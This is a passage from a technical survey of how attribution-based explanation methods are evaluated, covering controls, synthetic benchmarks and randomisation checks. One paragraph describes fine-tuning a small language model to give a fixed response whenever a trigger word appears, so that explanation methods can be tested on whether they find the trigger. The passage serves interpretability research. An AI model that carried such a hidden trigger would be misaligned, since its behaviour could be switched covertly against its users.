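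The study also has to describe the operations in order. LATEC's description is incomplete. Its flow chart shows the 50 scores being normalised within each combination of method, metric, dataset and network, while another part of the appendix describes normalisation for each metric and dataset. Normalising each method separately can erase the differences between methods. For example, if one method scores 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and another scores 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, both sets of scores become 0, 0.5 and 1.

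A usable description would therefore state:

- the removal steps in each curve and their weights
- the direction of each metric
- the group of scores from which the minimum and maximum came
- whether ranking came before or after averaging over inputs and datasets, and whether each input or each dataset had equal weight
- the full list of methods in the ranking, and the treatment of ties and undefined scores
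- which metrics counted separately and which as a group
- for comparisons between models, the lowest and highest possible scores and the search that found them

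## Control explanations and models with known answers

Evaluators learn little from even a carefully combined score if an explanation made without the model would have scored just as well. They can check for this with a negative control, an explanation that contains no information about the model and should score badly. They can also use a positive control, a task or model whose important features they already know, so they can check whether an explanation identifies them.

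### Explanations made without the model

Each negative control exposes a different kind of false success:

| Control | How to make it | False success it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | Draw a random number for each feature | A score that almost any explanation would get |
| Matched random scores | Draw random scores that select as many features, or form patches as smooth, as the real explanation | An advantage from removing more of the input, or from removing it in larger pieces |
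| Edge detector | Filter the image for abrupt changes in brightness | A heatmap that only retraces outlines in the image |
| Centre-weighted map | Give the middle of the image the highest scores | An advantage from the habit of photographing things in the middle of the frame |
| Shuffled copy | Keep the real explanation's values but assign them to the wrong places | A metric that responds to the size of the attributions and not to where they fall |

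Plain random scores are the most common control, and in ERASER they showed that attention did no better than chance on one measure. But they are often too easy to beat. Suppose removing any word from a long review, important or not, lowers the probability by about 0.03. A method that picks ten words blindly gets a comprehensiveness of about 0.30, while a random two-word rationale gets about 0.06. The method beats the control only because it removes more words, and a random ten-word rationale would match it.

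In images, smoothness causes a similar problem. Removing pixels according to random scores deletes scattered dots, which leaves most of every object visible. Removing them according to a smooth heatmap deletes a solid patch and may hide a whole face, even if the heatmap has nothing to do with the model. A fairer control would be random scores blurred to the same smoothness, or the heatmap of a different image. Samek and colleagues avoided part of the problem because their random order applied to the same 9 × 9 regions as their heatmaps.

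An unmatched control can also be too hard to beat. Huang and Chan found this with random scores before they equalised the number of words kept.

Edge detectors and centre maps are harder to beat than random scores because they benefit from regularities in real images. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors, random scores and the input image itself as controls. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) compares explanation methods for video classifiers against a centre map and random scores.

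If an explanation method scores no better than an edge detector, its score is no evidence that its explanations depend on the model. The method may still be right, since the model may rely on edges. Randomising the model's weights tests for that dependence more directly.

### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

A single random explanation is a noisy control, because it may happen to be unusually good or bad. Averaging over many is more reliable, but the evaluator has to run the metric on each one. The quality gap estimate (QGE) from *Evaluate with the Inverse* is cheaper. If q is a metric on which higher is better, then

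QGE = q(explanation) − q(inverse explanation)

The inverse contains the same values in reverse order of importance. In the film review, "superb" and "drags" swap their attributions of 0.42 and −0.22, and "acting" and "plot" swap 0.14 and −0.04.

If an explanation scores far above its inverse, most random explanations probably score between the two. If both score about the same, the order of the features hardly matters on that input, even if the raw score is high.

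For a model that adds up its features, comparing an explanation with its inverse is as informative as comparing it with every possible explanation. In the weighted sum from the previous section, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the AOPCs of any removal order and its reverse sum to 1.25, and the average over all 24 orders is 0.625. QGE is therefore twice the difference between an order's AOPC and the average. The best order scores 0.75 and its reverse 0.50, which gives a QGE of 0.25.

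This can fail when features interact. Another model from the previous section returns 0.7 if feature 1 or 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 or 4 is present. Removing the features in the order 1, 3, 4, 2 gives an AOPC of 0.325, the lowest possible, while the average over all orders is about 0.42. The reverse order also scores 0.325, so QGE is zero, which is supposed to indicate average quality.

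*Evaluate with the Inverse* tests QGE on trained networks by scoring every possible ordering of the features in two small tabular datasets. The first has ten features and 3,628,800 orderings, and the second has nine features and 362,880 orderings. Over five inputs from each, the Kendall rank correlation between QGE and the raw score averaged 0.70 for the first dataset and 0.74 for the second. Subtracting the average score of random explanations preserved the order equally well only when the average included more than six of them, though QGE takes no more computation than using one random explanation.

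QGE's advantage over one random explanation varied. On ImageNet, the Spearman rank correlation with the raw score rose by 0.11 to 0.15 when the metric removed 32 × 32 blocks, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 when it removed single pixels. With Faithfulness Correlation the gain was about 0.01, which the paper attributes to that metric's instability from run to run.

These comparisons overstate QGE's advantage. Subtracting the same number from every score cannot change their order, so a random control changes the ranking only if the evaluator draws a new one for each explanation. The evaluator can avoid this by reusing the same random explanations for every method on a given input. QGE is still useful for checking a single explanation with little computation. To find out what share of random explanations it outperforms, or to calculate a p-value, the evaluator needs a sample of them.

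### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Null checks can also test the metric itself, by asking whether its score collapses when the explanation becomes worthless. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, do this for a metric of their own. They turn an explanation into a predictor and measure how well it reproduces the model's outputs on new data. For each feature j they need a curve cⱼ that shows how far each value of the feature raises or lowers the output. They then read off one value per feature and add them up:

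Rebuilt prediction = constant + Σ cⱼ(xⱼ), summed over all features j

Two of the methods they compare produce such curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the model's average output when an analyst sets one feature to the same value in every row of the data. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the effects of small changes within narrow ranges of the feature. SHAP and LIME give attributions only for individual rows, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the rows into 20 bins by feature value and average the attributions in each bin.

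The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for a predictor that always returns the model's average output, and negative for anything worse. The experiment used 13 real datasets, four types of model and 20 random splits of each dataset, and compared the intact curves with two null versions. One shuffles each curve's heights among the feature values, and the other replaces the curve with random noise of the same amplitude.

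| Method | Intact | Shuffled | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | −0.380 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | −0.693 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | −0.617 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | −0.196 |

Every null version scores below zero, so the metric does respond to the content of the explanation. But the size of the fall doesn't measure quality. LIME falls least because its fitting procedure shrinks its coefficients, so its null curve is nearly flat and close to predicting the average. If a null predictor is unrelated to the model's output, halving its height brings its R² three quarters of the way back to zero. A study that reported only the gap between each method and its null would favour methods that estimate large effects.

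#### A control with no explanation in it

Binning might itself create useful curves, which would favour SHAP and LIME. To test this, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's own outputs instead of attributions and refitted the weight of each curve in the sum. This control reached an average R² of 0.781. With the same refitting, PDP scored 0.805, ALE 0.806 and SHAP 0.823.

The evidence is weaker than their conclusion that the control loses to every explanation method. In tests paired by dataset, the p-value was 0.001 for SHAP and 0.011 for PDP, but 0.08 for ALE, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. After refitting, LIME scored 0.762, which is lower than the control. The control achieved 95 per cent of SHAP's score of 0.823, so most of that score was available without an explanation.

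SHAP's lead also depends on correlations between features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is the best approximation to the model among all sums of one-feature curves. SHAP was slightly worse than PDP, by 0.005, on five artificial datasets with independent features, but better by 0.096 on the real datasets.

#### Which metrics notice the damage

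They then tested six metrics on pairs of explanations, one intact and one deliberately damaged, and recorded how often each metric rated the intact one better. The rate expected by chance is 0.5. The noise is measured in units of each curve's amplitude.

| Metric | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilt predictions | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
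| Max-sensitivity (stability under small input changes) | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Infidelity detected strong noise but scored the shuffled copy as better than the original about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer think infidelity, as they ran it, mainly tests magnitude. Noise makes attributions larger, while shuffling keeps the same set of curve heights. An evaluator who used only noise as a control would have missed this problem.

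The complexity and sparseness metrics usually gave the damaged explanation a better score, because noise tends to inflate a few features, making the explanation look more concentrated. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, but a benchmark that averages them with faithfulness metrics will reward some of the damage. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that they damaged the curves rather than the original attributions, which may favour their own metric. They do not claim that it is better than Faithfulness Correlation.

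An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs without being faithful. Suppose two columns of a table always contain the same value and the model uses only one of them. An explanation that credits the other column will reproduce the predictions equally well, and an evaluator who doesn't know which column the model uses can't catch the error. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) make this objection to output-based fidelity scores in general in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*.

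### XAI-TRIS: images with known shapes

Artificial data can supply at least part of that knowledge. For XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues generated 64 × 64 grey images containing tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. A classifier has to tell two classes apart in one of four problems:

| Problem | What distinguishes the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T-shape near the top left or an L-shape near the bottom right, added to the background |
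| Multiplicative | The same shapes, multiplied with the background |
| Moving | A T-shape or an L-shape, at any position and in any of four orientations |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image; in one class both are added or both subtracted, in the other one is added and one subtracted |

Each problem comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels are correlated, and photographs from ImageNet. That makes twelve datasets of 40,000 images each. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on each dataset, and a linear classifier on the linear problem. They adjusted the visibility of the shapes until average accuracy was at least 80 per cent, then applied 16 explanation methods to images the models had classified correctly.

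The correct answer is the set of pixels that the shapes occupy. One of the metrics, importance mass accuracy, is the share of an explanation's total importance that falls on those pixels:

Importance mass accuracy = importance on the correct pixels / importance on all pixels

Another metric, based on the earth mover's distance, measures how far the importance would have to move across the image to cover the shapes evenly.

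A negative control is necessary here too. In the linear problem, the two shapes occupy 512 of the 4,096 pixels before blurring, so a map that spreads its importance evenly will score about 0.125. In the moving problem, the single shape occupies only 64 pixels, so the same map will score about 0.016. A score of 0.10 is therefore worse than chance in the linear problem but about six times the chance level in the moving problem.

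#### What beat the explanation methods

The scores varied so much between problems and networks that Clark and colleagues decline to name a best method. In some settings, the controls matched or beat several explanation methods. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, which does not use the model, outperformed nearly all the explanation methods on the moving and XOR problems. According to the paper's abstract, popular methods often fail to "significantly" outperform random and edge-detector controls, but the main comparison uses box plots rather than significance tests.

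The Laplace filter succeeds partly because the shape's outline is almost the only sharp edge in a smoothed background, which makes these images unusually easy for an edge detector. Clark and colleagues also caution that the shapes in the moving problem were more conspicuous than objects usually are in practice. The result still shows that a heatmap in the right place is weak evidence that the method used information from the model.

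Networks with similar accuracy also received very different explanations. On the moving problem with smoothed backgrounds, the fully connected network was 99.5 per cent accurate and the convolutional network 100 per cent, but the convolutional network's explanations were much better. When the shapes stayed in fixed positions, the fully connected network's explanations were often better. Results for an explanation method on one architecture may therefore not apply to another.

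#### EXACT: a shared platform

Studies like this one cover only the methods their authors chose. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype website that would let anyone add a method to the comparison. Users download training data and a trained model, upload their method's code, and receive scores on a public leaderboard. The platform does not release the test images or correct answers. Because everyone explains the same model, differences in training cannot affect the ranking.

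Besides XAI-TRIS, the plan includes brain scans of healthy adults to which artificial lesions have been added, round in one class and irregular in the other. A third dataset has 8 × 8 images in which a conspicuous but irrelevant pattern overlaps the relevant one. At the time of the paper, Clark and colleagues had tested the prototype only on XAI-TRIS.

Keeping the answers secret does not fully protect the leaderboard. In three of the four tetromino problems, the correct pixels are the same for every image, so a program that always returned those pixels would get a perfect score without using the model. The platform's operators would need to inspect submissions or run them on a second model with a different correct answer.

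### When the data and the model disagree

The correct answers in XAI-TRIS describe how Clark and colleagues generated the images, but a trained network may work differently, for example by using only half of a shape. Importance mass accuracy allows for this because it does not penalise an explanation for leaving out correct pixels. A network that uses pixels outside the shapes is a more difficult case.

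Doing so may improve such a network's predictions. A suppressor variable is a feature that has no statistical relationship with the label on its own but helps the model remove noise from other features. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus some noise, x₁ = signal + noise, and another records only the noise, x₂ = noise. If the label depends on the signal, the ideal model calculates x₁ − x₂. With a signal of 2 and noise of 3, the inputs are 5 and 3, and multiplying each input by its gradient gives attributions of 5 and −3. If the noise is 300, the attributions are 302 and −300. The second sensor's attribution is always as large as the noise, even though that sensor alone provides no information about the label.

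In photographs, a patch of background that shows the lighting can act as a suppressor, since the model can use it to correct the brightness of the object. Smoothed noise creates suppressors in XAI-TRIS, because the noise in a pixel just outside a shape is correlated with the noise inside it. Most explanation methods scored worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors.

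They count importance on a suppressor as a false positive. But the model does use the suppressor, because changing x₂ changes the output, so an explanation that gave x₂ zero importance would misdescribe the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate the two ideas of a correct answer that conflict here. One concerns the process that generated the data, and the other concerns the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation.

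Clark and colleagues accept in *EXACT* that suppressors can be useful to a model and that trained models seem to use them. They defend penalising explanations that highlight suppressors because users often assume that a highlighted feature is related to the outcome. A doctor who sees a suppressor highlighted in a scan, for example, may take it for a sign of disease. This risk is a sound reason to warn doctors, but it does not make the explanation unfaithful to the model. For someone checking what the model does, the benchmark can penalise a method for correctly highlighting a feature the model uses.

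The objection is weaker for the datasets with independent noise. Their background pixels contain no information about the noise inside the shapes, so an ideal classifier would ignore the background. If an explanation assigns importance to it, either the explanation is wrong or the network is imperfectly trained, but the score does not distinguish between these two causes.

Evaluators can also measure the correct answer on the trained model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds by Hesse and colleagues. The evaluator removes one part of the bird, such as the wings, and takes the change in the model's output as that part's true importance. Because the images are artificial, the evaluator can remove a part without leaving a gap to fill. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. But, as in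 the credit example, removing one part at a time assigns no importance to either of two parts when each is sufficient alone.

### XAI-Units: models with hand-set weights

An evaluator who sets a model's weights by hand doesn't have to guess what training produced. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build small neural networks that each show one known behaviour, much as programmers write unit tests for single functions. They pair each network with artificial data and train an ordinary network on the same data for comparison.

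The table gives the mean squared error between the actual and expected attributions for four behaviours, averaged over five trials. In "meaningful zero", the output depends on a feature exactly when its value is zero, as when a heart rate of zero indicates cardiac arrest. In "interaction", a yes-or-no feature determines the weight of another feature. In "conflict", one feature cancels the effect of another. DeepLIFT explains a prediction by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

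| Method | Weighted sum | Meaningful zero | Interaction | Conflict | Conflict, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
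| LIME (linear fit) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

All six methods pass the simplest test. Multiplying the input by the gradient fails the meaningful-zero test because anything times zero is zero. In the conflict test, the cancelling feature switches off a hidden neuron, so the neuron's gradient becomes zero and the gradient-based methods assign zero importance to both features. Shapley value sampling does better, probably because it also evaluates combinations in which only one of the two features is present.

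The results table has no row for a random explanation, so readers cannot tell how bad an error of 0.175 is. The expected attributions also depend on a choice, even though the weights are known. Lee and colleagues derived them by setting features to a reference value, usually zero. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 2 when a switch is off and 5 when it is on, and that x is 1 and the switch is on. Relative to a reference where x is zero and the switch is off, the Shapley values are 3.5 for x and 1.5 for the switch. If the expected answer assigns all 5 to x, this split counts as an error, although it only divides the joint effect differently. This may explain some of the errors in the interaction column.

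#### A fault in a popular library

The benchmark gave more decisive results about software. One of the hand-set networks is a classifier in which some features add the same amount to the raw score of every class. The probabilities depend only on differences between the raw scores, so these features don't affect the probabilities and should get no credit.

Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT failed this test badly. Lee and colleagues traced the failure to a normalisation step. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends this step when explaining raw scores, but Captum applied it when explaining probabilities instead. The error was 62.9 with Captum's default, 0.99 for raw scores without normalisation, and zero for raw scores with it.

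The default version's error on the trained network was only 0.002, so testing DeepLIFT on that network alone would have given no reason to suspect a fault.

#### From small models to large ones

Setting the weights by hand resolves the objection about suppressors, because the evaluator knows what the model uses. But nobody deploys these networks, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance on them may not carry over to real ones. In their own conflict results, for example, Shapley value sampling had the lowest error on the hand-set network, but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were slightly ahead on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so that fewer gradients vanish. The trained network also had some prediction error, which makes the expected attributions less reliable for it.

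Lee and colleagues' image tests use only trained networks, so it is again unclear whether a low score comes from the network or the explanation method. When the background gave no clue to the class, about 95 per cent of the attribution fell on the relevant shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70 per cent for a vision transformer. They suggest that the transformer may draw on patches from anywhere in the image, but the methods may instead be worse at explaining transformers.

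Their largest test uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, so a good explanation should highlight that word. On the version that responds most reliably, replacing one token at a time scored 1.00, the maximum, while Shapley value sampling scored 0.67, LIME 0.37 and KernelSHAP 0.14.

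Integrated gradients scored lowest, at 0.04, although it had made no errors on six of the eight hand-set networks. Lee and colleagues point out that its straight-line path may not suit text, because there are no intermediate words between two words. The experiments on small networks did not test this, because the inputs were numbers or yes-or-no values. On a version of the language model that responded to the trigger less reliably, the five methods ranked in the same order, but none scored above 0.08.

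## Checking explanations against randomised models

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large trained network, but a researcher can destroy what the network has learned and see whether its explanations change. If a heatmap looks the same after random numbers have replaced every trained weight, it cannot depend on anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into the model-randomisation check. ("Saliency map" is another name for an attribution heatmap.)

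### The original experiments

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in three ways. Full randomisation replaces all the weights at once. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down towards the input, with a new heatmap produced after each step. Single-layer randomisation replaces the weights of one layer and leaves the others trained, which shows how much the heatmap depends on that layer. The main experiments used small networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose cascade had 17 steps.

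They measured the similarity between each new heatmap and the original in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the attributions, with their signs
- the same correlation after dropping the signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each heatmap

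A comparison of real heatmaps with random noise showed what a low similarity value looks like. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures.

A second check shuffles the training labels instead of the weights. A network can memorise arbitrary labels, and the one tested reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on the shuffled training data but did no better than chance on new images. If an explanation looks the same for this network and a properly trained one, it contains no information about how the images relate to their labels.

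| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Integrated gradients, input × gradient | Signs change almost at once, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |

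Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The heatmaps from the trained network and from a copy with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by one from guided backpropagation, also failed this check.

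Integrated gradients passes or fails depending on the similarity measure. Its signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the unsigned correlation stayed high because integrated gradients, like input × gradient, multiplies by the input. For example, if a row of five pixels has values 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, random gradients of 0.5, −1.2, 0.7, −0.4 and 1.1 give attributions of 0, 0, 0.63, −0.32 and 0. Another random draw might give 0, 0, −0.45, 0.72 and 0. The signs have flipped, but the same two pixels stand out, so a person would see the same shape in both heatmaps.

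Heatmaps from a random network can outline objects even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, in which the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is constant across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the heatmap resembles the output of an edge detector. They concluded that one cannot tell by looking at heatmaps whether an explanation depends on the model.

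### When the random network deserves the same heatmap

The check assumes that the trained and random networks should have different explanations. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether this holds depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network's output may also depend mainly on the digit. The correct heatmap would then show the digit for both networks. ImageNet photographs often have a single object in the centre, which could cause the same problem.

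In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the evaluator uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the comparison over several tasks. If S(x; M) is the heatmap for image x and model M, then

Effect of training on the heatmap = Σ [S(x; model trained on task t) − S(x; random model)] × P(t | x), summed over tasks t

The original check is the special case with only ordinary tasks. They added tasks in which a trained network has to attend to something a random one would not:

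- In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise the altered images.
- In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the addition and another the digit.
- In the third, they placed two ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

Guided backpropagation now produced clearly different heatmaps for trained and random networks. In the third task, the trained network's heatmap covered only the espresso, while the random network's covered both pictures. The plain gradient did equally well, so these tasks gave no reason to prefer guided backpropagation.

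The evidence consists of example heatmaps for two explanation methods, without similarity scores. The heatmaps show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But someone debugging an ordinary ImageNet classifier needs to know whether the method responds on that task, and success on images of espressos and baboons does not show that it does. The averaged check is also easy to pass, since a difference on a single artificial task makes the total nonzero. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the check may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

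### What survives randomisation from the top

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from conflicting results on two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly in the cascading check but clearly outperformed the gradient, input × gradient and integrated gradients in a removal test. The removal test replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches. The experiments covered three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

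Binder and several of his co-authors developed relevance propagation, so they had a stake in explaining its poor result. The contradiction also depends on which removal metrics one trusts. In LATEC, the large benchmark described earlier, relevance propagation had a worse mean faithfulness rank than integrated gradients. But Binder and his co-authors' main arguments against the check do not rely on the removal test.

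#### Noise lowers the similarity

The first argument concerns SSIM. One of the factors in its formula is

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + C)

where C is a small constant. If the two heatmaps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the whole expression is close to zero, which counts as the best possible result. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues gives a concrete figure. Two heatmaps of pure Gaussian noise had an average SSIM of 0.0002, so a method that ignored the model and returned new random numbers each time would pass perfectly.

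Correlations have the same fault. Suppose the stable parts of two heatmaps have a correlation of 0.6. If each heatmap also contains independent noise with the same variance as its stable part, the measured correlation falls to 0.3. A method that adds this noise therefore looks more sensitive to the weights than one that doesn't, even if the two are otherwise identical. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may help explain why they do so well in the check.

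#### Trained lower layers still shape the output

The second argument is that a partly randomised network keeps some of its old behaviour, and a faithful explanation should reflect this. Such a network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the random upper part. If a pixel does not affect φ(x), it cannot affect the network's output, whatever the weights of g. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of the image network VGG-16, heatmaps from relevance propagation still showed features such as the surface of a lake and a patch of grass as irrelevant.

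In ResNets, skip connections preserve even more of the signal because they carry a layer's input past its random weights and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. The heatmap barely changed, and a larger change would have made it less faithful to the randomised network.

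Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Suppose the last trained layer has ten units that are each ten times as active as ten others, and random weights connect all of them to a unit above. If the strong units' combined contribution is positive, the theorem gives the weak ones only about a 3 per cent chance of matching it. In many explanation methods, larger contributions lead to larger attributions, so the same regions of the image will usually dominate before and after randomisation.

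A heatmap can therefore change too much as well as too little, and the check cannot show how much change is right. Binder and colleagues accept its basic principle but recommend using it only to test whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods that pass. They also suggest that starting the randomisation from the input layer might be more informative, because this destroys the strong activations that otherwise persist.

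### The smooth and efficient variants

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to repair the check, both available in Quantus. In the formulas below, e is the explanation from the trained model and ê is the one from the randomised model.

The smooth version deals with noise. It makes N copies of the input, adds a little random noise to each, and averages the explanations before comparing them:

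Smooth score = similarity( average of e over N copies, average of ê over N copies )

A lower score is still better. Scores largely settled by N = 50. On ImageNet, smoothing raised the similarity most for gradient-based methods, as expected from the argument about noise, and hardly affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, then noise accounts for only a small part of the gap.

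The efficient version drops the similarity measure altogether. It assumes that an explanation of a fully randomised network should be more disordered than an explanation of the trained one, and measures disorder by entropy. The evaluator sorts the attributions into bins and calculates the share pᵢ in each:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Efficient score = [H(ê) − H(e)] / H(e)

A positive score means disorder increased. In the film review, dividing the range from −0.22 to 0.42 into four equal bins puts "drags", "acting" and "superb" each in a separate bin and the other five words together in the fourth, giving an entropy of 1.07. If the random network's attributions fell evenly into the four bins, two words in each, the entropy would be 1.39 and the score 0.29.

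This needs only two explanations per input, and pure noise no longer gets a perfect result, because it is equally disordered before and after randomisation. But the score does not depend on which words receive the attributions. If randomisation moved the same eight values to different words, so that "the" received 0.42 and "superb" received 0, the explanation would have changed completely, but the score would still be zero.

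Hedström and colleagues compared ten attribution methods and a random one on four combinations of dataset and network. The rankings differed considerably between the original and efficient versions of the check. Guided backpropagation, the method best known for failing the original check, moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad under the efficient version. No method was consistently best, and in some settings relevance propagation, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random attributions.

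They also tested the reliability of the three versions in 16 settings. In every setting, at least one new version beat the original, but each new version lost to the original in four settings, and many differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

The explanations from all ten methods changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so Hedström and colleagues consider all ten to have passed a yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change for guided backpropagation. An evaluator who wants a binary result therefore needs to decide in advance how much change counts as a pass.

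### What a pass proves

Passing the randomisation test proves that an explanation depends on the model's weights, but not that it describes what the weights do. A program that used the weights to seed a random-number generator and returned the resulting numbers as attributions would pass, because any change to the weights would completely change its output, but the attributions would be useless. The test can also give a faithful method and its exact opposite the same result, because reversing the order of features in every explanation doesn't change the rank correlation between the explanations of the trained and randomised models.

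Sarpong and Commey describe the weight and label checks as necessary but not sufficient for calling an attribution an explanation. "Necessary" needs qualifying, because an unchanged heatmap is a fault only if the basis for the network's output has changed, and partial randomisation may not change it.

Papers still differ on how they treat this check. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) presents it as a test of faithfulness and reports that correlations fall as layers are randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticisms by Binder and colleagues and calls the check a complementary diagnostic. However, it then ranks the version of its own method with the lowest similarity as best, which is the kind of ranking Binder and colleagues had warned against.

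Methods that rely on random sampling also need a comparison between two runs on the same trained network. If those runs have a correlation of only 0.7, a correlation of 0.65 between explanations of the trained and randomised networks is weak evidence that the explanations depend on the weights. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) includes this comparison. Any further drop in similarity after randomisation is then more likely to come from the change in weights. The removal-based methods in that paper reliably passed the randomisation test.

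### A dead salmon and a random language model

The check by Adebayo and colleagues is based on the idea of a statistical randomisation test but doesn't produce a p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a full test for attributions, probes and other explanations of a network's internal workings. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is positive, from the network's activations (the values of its units as it processes an input).

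The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found activity significantly related to the task in parts of its brain. The analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons, even though a brain scan involves a huge number of separate measurements.

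The paper reports a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random ones. The network processes 300 sentences from IMDb reviews, and its activations are averaged over each sentence. Several summaries of these activations correlate with the sentence's sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicts sentiment better than guessing.

The two results have different causes. According to the paper, a correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, as with the salmon. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it relies on real information. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that sentences containing "superb" tend to be positive. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

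#### The steps of the test

To find out whether a result reflects what a network learned, the test compares it with results from networks that cannot have learned it:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits its model, such as a probe's accuracy on new data.
2. Calculate T for the trained model.
3. Build B null models, for example by drawing new random weights B times.
4. Apply the same explanation method to each null model and calculate T again.
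5. Count how many null models score at least as high as the trained one.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 null models match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p-value with B null models is 1/(B + 1), so a single test needs at least 20 null models to get below 0.05. Running many tests at once requires more. An analyst who tests all 12 layers of the standard BERT model and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null models.

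The paper claims that no dead salmons (spurious findings) can remain if the null models have completely random weights. This is too strong, because at a threshold of 0.05, up to one random network in twenty will still pass the test by chance.

For attributions, the paper suggests setting T to the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions. Adebayo and colleagues compared two explanations with each other, whereas this test compares each explanation with its own model. Consider the linear model from earlier, which scores a two-pixel image as 3a + b. Multiplying the input by the gradient exactly predicts the effect of setting either pixel to zero, so T is 1. T is also 1 for any linear model with random weights, so every null model ties with the trained one, p is 1, and a perfect explanation fails the test.

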